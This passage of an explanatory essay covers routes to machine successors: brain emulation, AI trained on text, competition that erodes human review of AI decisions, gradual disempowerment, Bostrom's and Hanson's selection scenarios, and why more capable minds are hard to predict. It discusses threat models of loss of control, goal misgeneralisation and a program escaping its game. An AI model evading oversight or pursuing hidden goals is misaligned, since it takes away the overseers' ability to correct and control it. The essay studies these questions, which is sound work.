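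Mapping has become much cheaper, falling from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill at least 2 billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless see no fundamental barrier, because a preserved brain can be stored for years before it is imaged.

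Translation is harder than scanning because a living brain's activity has to be recorded as it happens. The most complete recording so far captured about 80% of the neurons in a young zebrafish's brain at once, and most such recordings are too slow to catch neurons firing. Physical limits may rule out complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future. Brain maps also show little of the brain's chemistry, and nobody knows how much of it an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. The plan is sensible, but it depends on the rules carrying over from flies and fish to people.

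In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model of the fly brain to a simulated body, and it plans to emulate a mouse within two years (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). The virtual fly walks, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl, but it can't form memories because nothing that happens to it changes its connections (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). A person copied this way might hold a conversation but wouldn't remember it afterward. On Zanichelli and colleagues' scale for changes in connections, a network with fixed connections belongs at the end for pure simulations.

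After the release of the male fly's wiring map, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of one of these virtual flies had trained it on a single track, and the fly made little use of what it saw. The wiring does produce some behaviour. *The cyborg fly* (2026) finds that reflexes survive in a fly with engineered actuators, though coordination needs stand-ins.

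Computer hardware is a smaller obstacle than missing data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take 1–2 terabytes of memory, several times what the largest AI chips hold. If human neurons needed no more memory than mouse neurons, simulating a human brain would take 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips. Large AI data centres have far more, although moving signals between the chips fast enough would be difficult.

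Chalmers doubted that emulation is extendible. Better scanning can make a copy more accurate, but not more intelligent than the original. To surpass the original, engineers would have to run the copy faster, make many copies or alter it.

### Replacing neurons one by one

Because the scan destroys the brain, many people suspect that the original person would die. In a thought experiment that Chalmers has analysed in detail, the replacement is gradual. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The rest of your brain receives the same signals as before, so you notice nothing. They replace the other neurons one by one until only chips remain. You have behaved normally throughout and kept telling the surgeons that you feel fine, but do you still feel anything?

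Chalmers argues that you would almost certainly still have experiences if your brain were gradually replaced with chips that worked the same way. If the all-chip brain felt nothing, your experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded. A sudden end would mean that one tiny replacement switched off all your experience without changing how your brain worked. If it faded, at some stage bright red would look faint pink to you while you sincerely believed it looked bright red. You would be thinking clearly but badly wrong about your own experience. Chalmers accepts that this is logically possible but finds it very hard to believe.

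Someone who thinks experience depends on living cells can accept that it would fade. The chips would keep your beliefs and reports the same even if your experience changed, so your saying that all is well would not show that it is. The two sides then disagree about how absurd it is to be that wrong about oneself, and no test of behaviour could settle this. The argument also assumes a perfect chip. Real neurons grow, respond to hormones and exchange chemicals with the cells around them, so the chip's designers would need to know which biological details matter, and not knowing this is also the obstacle to emulation.

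Even if Chalmers is right about experience, the all-chip brain may not be the same person. The thought experiment matters for succession mainly because it connects two of the routes. The patient begins as an augmented human and ends as something very like an emulation, and no single operation marks the change. Surgeons can't do this yet, because today's implants read from neurons or stimulate them but don't replace them.

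### A thousand years in one

Suppose an emulation runs 1,000 times faster than the brain it came from. In one calendar year it experiences

1,000 × 1 year = 1,000 subjective years.

A subjective year then takes 8 hours and 46 minutes, and a generation of 25 years takes about nine days. Your emulated friends would age 38 years while you were on a two-week holiday.

A town of such emulations might start in January with our language, laws and jokes. By the end of December, its people would have lived through about a thousand years. Most English speakers today can't read eleventh-century English without studying it, even though every generation since has tried to teach its children to speak properly. The town might change more slowly than England did, because its founders needn't die and could preserve the old ways. It might also change faster if people edited their own minds. Either way, the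 town could start with our entire culture and still become foreign to us within a year or two.

This would happen only if the emulations talked mostly to one another. If you took a minute to answer an emulation's question, the wait would feel to it like almost 17 hours. Crops and chemical reactions wouldn't speed up either, so the emulations would have a thousand subjective years to discuss each calendar year's new data.

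Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity couldn't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. To go on living it would have to grow, and it might eventually feel little in common with the person it had been. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would face this problem within a few calendar years. That speed is only an illustration, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulating a mammal's brain in real time already strains computers, even with simplified neurons.

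### AI that learns from human text

Developers of today's leading AI systems start with a network of adjustable numbers and a vast collection of text, usually with images and computer code. First, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the network gives the actual next word a higher probability. To get good at this, the network has to learn grammar, facts and ways of arguing. Developers then train it on ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

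Text passes on concepts very well. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years, whereas training collections contain trillions. An AI system therefore inherits from a huge number of writers, including those who contradict one another.

Values carry over less straightforwardly. To predict what people write, a network has to model people with very different values, but it need not share anyone's aims. Later training favours some of these outlooks over others, and it can also instil aims the developers never intended. The network doesn't acquire bodily needs at all, even though it can describe thirst in detail. It also doesn't learn what people know but can't put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle.

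A language model also doesn't inherit anyone's memories, beyond what they wrote down. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a model trained on one person's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of that person would remember the event or admit that it couldn't.

Zheng and Meister's figures give a rough idea of how much a diary leaves out. Someone who typed at 10 bits per second for an hour a day over 50 years would produce about 80 megabytes. They estimate that the brain's synapses could store at most 50 terabytes, about 600,000 times as much. But they also estimate that a person's genes and a hundred years of learning supply less than 5 gigabytes, only about 60 times as much as the diary. If the smaller figure is right, a very full record of someone's life might preserve more of them than one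 would expect, although it would still lack whatever they never wrote down.

AI is the most clearly extendible of the three routes. Chalmers expected in 2010 that people who had built an AI by machine learning could soon build a better one by improving the learning method. Developers have since done this with larger networks, more computing power and better training. Imitation alone might have kept AI close to the level of the people it learned from. Practice on checkable problems can take it further, because a computer can confirm a proof that no human has written. Such practice works less well for politics or friendship, where no program can check the answer.

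AI is also far ahead in practice. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, and the most advanced emulation is a fly that can't remember anything, while AI systems already do a good deal of the world's paid work. AI is helping with emulation too. It traces the neurons in brain scans, and *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to write some of the code for its virtual fly. If humans are ever emulated, AI will probably have done much of the work.

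## How competition moves thinking to machines and what it selects for

An organisation can hand its thinking over to machines without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an insurance company has forty claims assessors. In its first year with AI, the software reads each claim and suggests a payment, and an assessor decides. The suggestions are usually good, so by the third year the software decides and the assessor only approves. An assessor who has agreed with the last 200 decisions tends to read the next one quickly.

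In the fifth year a rival starts paying small claims within a minute. The company can match this only if it stops waiting for human approval, so it pays small claims without review and raises the size limit every year. By the fifteenth year most decisions get no human review.

The company has also not hired junior assessors for a decade, because the software does the work that juniors used to learn on. The people who could judge a claim unaided have retired. If managers wanted people to assess claims again, they would have to find trainees and someone to teach them, then pay claims slowly for years while rivals undercut them.

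*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) treats this last stage as a kind of debt. The savings appear at once, but the organisation loses the skills it needs to govern its own systems, and fewer junior jobs now mean fewer experts later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that the loss can begin before the machines work well, since few people will spend years learning a skill they expect to lose to automation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in public institutions. Each time officials are bypassed, the institution gets worse at exercising judgement, which makes the next bypass look more sensible.

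How fast skills actually fade is uncertain, and an organisation can deliberately maintain them, as airlines do by making pilots practise flying by hand. But practice costs money every year and helps only in an emergency, so it is easy to cut when prices are falling.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a machine takes 1 second over each step of a job and a person needs 60 seconds to check one. If the work waits for each check, and people check a fraction *f* of the steps, the average time per step is

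1 + 60 × *f* seconds.

A step takes 1 second without checks. Checking 10% of steps makes the job take 7 times as long, and checking 1% makes it take 1.6 times as long. A company that checks 1% of steps can therefore do more than four times as much work in the same time as a rival that checks 10%.

Faster machines increase the pressure to check less. If the machine speeds up to a tenth of a second per step, checking 1% of the steps makes the job take 7 times as long as it would with no checks. To get back to 1.6 times as long, the company would have to check only one step in a thousand.

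The company could let the machine carry on and check its work afterwards. The cost would then be mostly wages. At 1 second per step, a machine running day and night takes 86,400 steps a day. Checking 10% of them would keep 18 people busy for eight hours each, and checking 1% would take about two people. However, late checks find mistakes only after the damage is done, and small random samples miss most of them. If one step in a thousand is harmful, the machine takes about 86 harmful steps a day, and a 1% sample will catch about one.

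People can do better by choosing what to check, for example by looking only at large payments or having a second AI system flag anything odd. Either approach saves a lot of time, but if a second system does the flagging, it determines what people see. Kulveit and colleagues expect that much of the review of AI decisions will depend on AI.

### When delegation becomes a loss of control

Anthropic is further along this path than most organisations, since its models now write most of its new code. Models can write code much faster than people can read it, so reviewers face the same trade-off between speed and checking.

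This doesn't mean that Anthropic's staff have lost control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control exists at several levels, and one group can have it while another has lost it. The insurer's directors no longer control individual claims, but they can get honest claims paid within a day more reliably than before, if that is their goal. A customer who can't find anyone able to explain why her claim was refused has lost some control.

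*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from disempowerment by whether people can take power back. People regularly delegate while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and every realistic way of restoring it. By this standard, the insurer has delegated a great deal but is not permanently disempowered, because going back would be expensive but possible.

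### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a whole civilisation could take the same path as the insurer and become unable to go back. No AI system would need to seek power for this to happen.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people vote and shop, but more because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies pay people because they need their work, and they make what people want because people have money to spend. If machines do the work, companies have less reason to do either.

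Governments also rely on taxpayers, and on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. A state that collects its revenue from AI companies and polices its streets with machines can safely ignore its citizens. Culture has a cruder safeguard, because a belief system that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such a belief system in circulation without any living followers.

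Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to repair another shifts the burden without removing it. If the government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would come to depend on the state for their living at the same time as the state stopped depending on them.

Competition makes it hard to stop handing thinking to machines. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to companies that don't, and states face the same pressure from other states. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that the pressure may begin while people are still working. Teams of people and AI assistants could outcompete people working alone, even if what the teams produce drifts away from the values of their human members.

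Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy.

The best real-world evidence comes from rentier states, countries whose governments live off oil or similar income instead of taxing their people. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Their citizens live fairly well but have little say in government, which is much closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. Norway also has oil but remains a democracy, probably because it was one long before it found oil. That supports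 the paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still have reasons to care what voters think.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Critics think the weak point in the argument is that machines have owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may vanish but points out that people will own the machines by default. All income would then go to human owners, except for anything the AI systems earned themselves, which people could tax. The likely result is extreme inequality, with a few owners and officials holding nearly all the power. The essay guesses that a world where everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what people want, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

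In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asks for a single plausible story in which control passes to AI and no shareholder, dictator or corrupt politician ends up rich. The request is fair, because the paper describes the pressures in much more detail than how the last powerful humans would lose their positions.

A defender of the paper replies to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that property lasts only as long as a state enforces it, and that culture shapes what the owners want in the first place. Formal power can also become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although he has little say in how it is spent. Another commenter objects that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. The example therefore supports both sides,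 since British monarchs did lose power peacefully in the end, but only after violence had shown who would win a fight.

Suppose an owner's AI manager works almost perfectly, but each year 1% of her wealth goes to purposes she would reject. After a century, she would direct 37% as much wealth as an owner whose manager made no such errors, and after five centuries, less than 1% as much. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues depends on such losses persisting. Their critics expect people to use millions of very capable AI systems to find and fix the errors. They also say that if AI can be made to pursue what people want, handing over decisions could be good, because people often decide badly.

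Most people would lose most of their influence whoever is right, but the answer matters more for succession. If forty owners set all the goals and machines do everything else, humans still make the most important decisions, even though machines do most of the thinking.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection. Stories of gradual decline include many feedback loops that worsen the decline and almost none that counteract it, but people do resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many workers threatened today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries will also respond differently, with Europe likely to regulate more than the United States, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

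Jedlička is right that resistance will change how thinking moves to machines, but it may not change the outcome. He admits that machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so each job that machines take over weakens the next strike. People who want to resist therefore have more power early than late. One country's restraint also has little effect on the rest of the world if its rivals carry on.

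### Bostrom's two scenarios

Once machines do most of the thinking, competition among them could affect what kinds of mind survive. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways a thriving economy could end up containing almost nothing of value. Both begin with emulations of human brains.

He calls the first scenario the mindless outsourcers:

1. People copy themselves into computers, and the copies compete for work.
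2. Researchers learn to separate a mind into modules for particular abilities, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules taken from different minds.
3. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread.
4. Renting the best arithmetic module becomes cheaper than running one's own, so an emulation deletes its own. Later it rents language, and eventually a service that manages its personal life.
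5. Emulations that keep all their abilities are like people who knit their own jumpers. They enjoy it, but they have less left over to pay for new copies.
6. In the end, modules trade with other modules, and no whole person is left.

*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) extends this to a future in which no conscious experience remains. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises his later version of the scenario, in which Earth might have an advanced civilisation with nobody there to benefit from it.

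In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", minds stay whole and may stay conscious. Copying replaces childbirth as the main way minds multiply, so the number of copies a mind has depends on how much computer hardware it can afford. People enjoy jokes, music, sport and friendship partly because these helped their ancestors find mates and allies. A copy may have no such need, since an employer can inspect its record or test it directly. Copies that skip the fun can spend more on hardware, so they multiply faster. Eventually nearly everyone does repetitive work all the time, "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", in Bostrom's words.

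Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from the 2014 book, warns against assuming that these workers would be miserable. A very different mind might not feel as you would if you worked constantly and never saw your family again. If cheerful workers get more done, competition would favour cheerfulness. The minds in Bostrom's second scenario might therefore be contented, but everything else that people now care about would be lost.

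In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman produced a similar result in the laboratory. He put a virus's RNA, the molecule that carries its genes, in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The RNA no longer needed the genes for the virus's protein coat, and shorter strands copied faster, so after 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. *Technology will destroy human nature* uses this as a model of what might happen to people as technology removes the conditions that made their traits useful. The experiment shows that selection can quickly remove 95% of a molecule once its surroundings do what the lost parts used to do. Unlike RNA, though, minds can foresee such a loss and try to prevent it.

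### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose a population contains two kinds of mind, and one kind grows faster than the other by a rate *s* per year. The ratio between them is then multiplied by *e*^(*st*) after *t* years. If the faster kind starts as a fraction *p*₀ of the population, its share at time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀*e*^(*st*) / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀*e*^(*st*)).

The variant reaches half the population when *t* = ln((1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀)/*s*. The table lists these times for a variant that starts as one mind in a thousand.

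| Growth advantage per year | 1% of the population | 10% | 50% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 years | 94 years | 138 years | 276 years |
| 0.5% | 462 years | 942 years | 1,380 years | 2,760 years |

An advantage one-tenth as large would take ten times as long to produce the same result. Starting from a smaller share of the population matters much less. With a 5% advantage, a group that starts as one mind in a million would reach half the population in 276 years, twice as long as a group that starts as one in a thousand.

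With an advantage of 5% a year, the variant is easy to ignore at first, since it is still only 1% of the population after 46 years. Anyone watching for it would then have another 92 years before it reached half, which is plenty of time. But software can multiply much faster than people. If the advantage were 5% a month, the variant would go from 1% to half in under eight years.

A group's share of the population can also shrink while its numbers grow. Suppose the original minds grow by 1% a year and the variant by 6%. After 276 years the original minds are only 0.1% of the population and have lost nearly all their influence, but there are about 16 times as many of them as at the start. Competition would wipe them out only if it deprived them of something they need to survive, such as energy or space.

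### What the argument needs

For selection to work this way, minds must vary, pass on their differences and be unable to agree on limits.

Bostrom's outsourcers win only if rented modules can together do everything a whole mind can, at lower cost. Nobody knows whether this is possible, so competition may have no such minds to select. Perhaps any mind intelligent enough to solve hard problems must also have consciousness, curiosity or a sense of humour. Bostrom doesn't claim to know either, but he argues that we have no good reason to be confident that the traits we value will always give minds a competitive advantage.

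Inheritance would be more reliable than in biology, because a computer can copy a program exactly. Exact copying could help selection by preserving every small advantage, but it could also stop selection, because a mind that wanted its descendants to love music could copy that trait unchanged and check that they still had it. Change would then come only from minds that wanted it, although one such mind in a thousand would be enough to satisfy the formula.

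Today's AI systems fit the biological picture less well. They don't have offspring, because developers train each new model. But developers reuse data and methods, which works somewhat like inheritance, and Jedlička expects early choices to leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. Buyers then select among the models. A few companies make nearly all the leading models, so there are far fewer variants than in Bostrom's world of competing copies, but those companies can deliberately change a model much faster than blind selection could.

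Weak coordination offers the best hope of avoiding Bostrom's scenarios. If most minds value friendship and music, they can tax the minds that don't, or forbid anyone to create such minds.

### A single decision-maker at the top

Bostrom's remedy relies on this possibility. He proposes a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. A singleton could ban certain kinds of mind, or it could tax minds that outsource everything and subsidise those that stay whole. A tax that reduced the outsourcers' advantage from 5% a year to 0.5% would delay the halfway point from 138 years to 1,380. To stop them gaining ground, the tax would have to remove the whole advantage.

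The formula also shows why Bostrom wants one authority for the whole world. If every region adopts the tax except one, which holds a thousandth of the world's population and grows 5% faster as a result, that region will hold half the population after 138 years unless the others can shut it out or force it to comply.

But a singleton has serious dangers. When many states compete, people can see which policies fail and can sometimes leave a bad government. They would lose both abilities under a singleton, because its policies would apply everywhere. To enforce rules about what minds may be like, it would have to inspect everyone's software, and an emulation's software is its mind. If machines ran the singleton and it needed nothing from people, it would also be the kind of state that Kulveit and colleagues fear. *Technology will destroy human nature* doubts that any singleton will succeed and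 expects humanity to vanish.

The choice is between a slow loss through competition and a large, immediate concentration of power. If harmful variants would take centuries to spread, it makes sense to watch for them and try treaties first. If the variants could take over within a few years, a singleton is easier to justify, but a government set up so quickly is also more likely to be bad.

### Hanson's case for accepting competition

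The economist Robin Hanson expects much the same competition as Bostrom but is far less troubled by it. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of emulated workers, or "ems", who reject many of our values. He says that "To most ems, it seems good to be an em," and that they would seem no stranger to us than we would to our ancestors.

Another economist, Bryan Caplan, tested how far Hanson would take this. On Econlib (2016), Caplan reports that Hanson scored human extinction at 2 and reaching the age of ems at 5. If biological humans died out a year after the ems arrived, the score fell only to 4.9, a thirtieth of the gap between extinction and success. Caplan is appalled. In another Econlib post, he traces the disagreement to the word "descendants", which he takes to mean biological humans and Hanson takes to mean ems.

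In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson defends calling AIs in general our descendants. He counts as "genes" whatever shapes the behaviour of a person and their descendants, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture, not DNA. Because developers are giving AI systems human traits such as humour, friendship and a respect for law, he argues, those systems carry our genes and are literally our descendants. He compares holding AI back to forbidding people to leave Earth because their descendants in space might one day outnumber those at home.

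This shows that AI can be a descendant, which Roden's wide descent also allows, but not that people should welcome it. Hanson appeals to natural selection, which favours creatures that favour their descendants, but it also favours many things that people rightly resist. The comparison with space settlers also assumes that AI systems will really share the traits they display. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson paraphrases a reason Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give to doubt this. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, and they turned out to want ice cream and contraception, so we may not be able to tell from an AI's training on human culture what it will want once it is powerful.

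His better argument, in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, doesn't depend on what counts as a descendant. Human cultures change enormously, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our biological descendants would then soon have values very different from ours, even if nobody built AI. Anyone who objects to AI because its values might differ should therefore explain why it is acceptable for human values to drift just as far. One answer is that human descendants would still have human bodies, so they would still feel hunger, pain and attachment to their children. This would limit how far their values could drift, at least until they altered their bodies.

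Hanson also thinks that a society can't escape competition by refusing to adapt. In an interview on The Trajectory, he warns that our civilisation is losing the ability to adapt and, unless it radically changes course, will probably collapse and be replaced by one that adapts better. On this view, a world that protected its present values from all competition would eventually lose them anyway.

He hopes that older minds left behind by competition could retire and live off their investments, much as the critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* expect owners to do. But he calls this "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace.

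## Why the moves of a more capable mind are hard to predict

Vinge's claim that successors will be incomprehensible is partly a claim about prediction, and chess shows why prediction is hard. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it did by making the move you expected it to make in your position. So if you can't play that well, you can't always predict its moves.

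Vingean unpredictability is being unable to foresee an agent's exact actions because it is more capable than you are. It applied even to Deep Blue's programmers, who knew how the program chose its moves but couldn't work through enough positions to predict which move it would choose.

Machines will face the same problem when they design better machines, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. If a machine could check in advance what its successor would do in every situation, it would already know everything the successor could work out, so the successor would be no smarter. The designer therefore has to judge the new machine in more general terms. In a long line of successors, each generation might find the next as hard to predict as we find the first.

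The argument applies only to tasks at which the other mind is better, and it rules out predicting all of that mind's moves, not some of them. For example, a beginner can often see that Deep Blue is about to take an undefended queen.

### Predicting who will win

Someone who can't predict a more capable mind's moves may still predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. For either player, he would guess the move that looked best to him, so his guesses would be the same. But he would still predict that Kasparov will win, because he believes Kasparov is the better player.

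Chess ratings put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, a player whose opponent is rated *d* points higher has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Opponent's advantage in rating points | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |

A player rated 1,000 Elo points below her opponent can expect to score about three points in a thousand games. Before a game starts, she can be almost certain that she will lose, but she can't name the moves that will beat her. A wider gap in skill makes the result easier to predict but the moves harder to predict. *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises* quotes Yudkowsky, who calls this "a weird balance."

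A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion page for the earlier essay, saw nothing weird about predicting an outcome without being able to predict the moves that lead to it. Coins aren't intelligent, the commenter argued, yet we can predict that about half of many fair tosses will be heads without being able to predict any single toss.

Uncertainty about a stronger chess player's moves differs from uncertainty about a coin toss, because you can still expect the player to win. Suppose you write down the probability you give to each of Deep Blue's possible moves in every position, and an engineer builds an imitation that picks moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move would be the same for both players. But you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against the imitation, because it would sometimes pick moves that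 really were bad. You would expect an imitation coin built in the same way to give the same results as the real one.

If Deep Blue plays a move that you thought was poor, you should suspect that you missed something, whereas the same move from the imitation is probably a blunder.

To forecast the outcome of a more capable mind's actions, you have to know what it is trying to achieve. For Deep Blue, the rules of chess define the goal. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the goal is much harder to know for AI systems that learn their aims in training. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its developers may believe that it has learned to solve mazes, when it has really learned to prefer red floors. If it later gets red paint, it may start painting the ground. If the developers can discover the robot's goal only by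 predicting its behaviour, they can't use the goal to make that prediction.

This is a serious problem for forecasts about successors, though it doesn't make them impossible. Developers can test a system in many situations before they rely on it, and almost all agents may share certain goals, such as acquiring resources. But a confident forecast in the style of the Elo formula requires both a large gap in ability and a known goal, and people may not know a successor's goal even when the gap is large.

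### Why the domain matters

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't think of all the strategies it might use. This depends on the domain as well as the agent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where the best possible player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Greater intelligence doesn't help there, because people have already found the best moves.

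This holds only while the agent keeps to moves within the game. Arbital gives the joking example of a program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. But every computer is part of the physical world, where people know far fewer of the possible moves than they do in a game.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best ones, to make an oscillator. The algorithm instead used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The algorithm was far less intelligent than the people running it, so an agent can surprise us just by considering options we overlook. Vingean unpredictability is therefore only one cause of cognitive uncontainability.

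Arbital also describes a strong form of this unpredictability, in which people wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but they wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool the house, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

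How much our successors' moves will surprise us depends on how well we understand the domain. We understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. We understand human psychology much less well, so a more capable mind could probably find new ways to persuade people. We may also be wrong about which domains we understand, as people in earlier centuries often were.

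### Popper on future knowledge

The future would be hard to predict even if no mind ever surpassed ours. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the main steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. We can't predict by scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow.
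3. We therefore can't predict the future course of history.

The second step relies on the idea that anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

Popper admitted this was not a logical proof. He later offered one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises as showing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a predictor can't state a result until it has done the work that leads to it, and by then it has made the discovery. Popper applied this to a whole society by treating it as one large predictor.

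*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) uses a related argument against Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that can predict everything in a clockwork universe. The demon can't correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?", because both yes and no would be wrong. Adding a second demon doesn't help, because the two together form a larger demon that can't answer a question of the same kind. An earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, concludes that a universe can't contain two scientists who are both infallible in their calculations about it.

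Popper's argument applies to history only so far as new knowledge affects events, so it allows a good deal of forecasting. In McDonough's example, Malthus's prediction of mass starvation failed because he couldn't foresee what people would learn about producing food. But conditional predictions are still possible, such as what a tax cut would do to an economy this year. So are general ones, such as that chemists will know more in 2076 than they do now, even if we can't say what they will have learned.

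The argument also doesn't stop one mind from predicting another. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) imagines Alice predicting what Bob will do. She needs only slightly more computing power than he has. She can't tell him the prediction beforehand, because he might do the opposite, but she can put it in a sealed envelope and let him open it afterwards. So successors with more computing power than we have might predict us quite well while we struggled to predict them. (They would also need detailed information about our brains, which may be much harder to get than computing power.)

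If we count successors as later members of our own society, Popper's argument applies to them, because their discoveries will be our society's future knowledge. But it applied equally to the Victorians, who couldn't predict the science of the twentieth century, so it gives no reason to expect that succession will suddenly reduce what people can foresee.

### How complex a predictor has to be

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved a more precise limit in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

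Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to complexity *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor.
2. Generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess.
3. The predictor gets every digit wrong, so it never learns this sequence.
4. The program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and an instruction to reverse each guess.
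5. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. A predictor that can learn everything up to complexity *n* can't be much simpler than *n*.

Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. It would get every digit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on wrong, even though a child could continue that sequence.

Random guessing doesn't get around the theorem. The generating program can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one, keeping the predictor's success rate at about half. More time or data doesn't help either, since Legg allowed the predictor unlimited amounts of both.

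But the theorem is about learning *every* sequence up to a certain complexity, and a simple predictor can still learn some extremely complex ones. If a sequence consists of a million random binary digits followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 will make about half a million mistakes and then no more. Similarly, a successor could be far more complex than a human being and still be easy to predict in some respects, if its behaviour followed a simple pattern.

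The proof matters most when one mind knows how another makes predictions and gains from surprising it, as in rock-paper-scissors. A successor that could model our forecasting methods might need little extra effort to defeat them. But one that wanted people to trade with it or trust it would have a reason to be predictable. People trying to predict a successor can also add to the complexity of a single brain by using libraries and computers.

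### Processes without shortcuts

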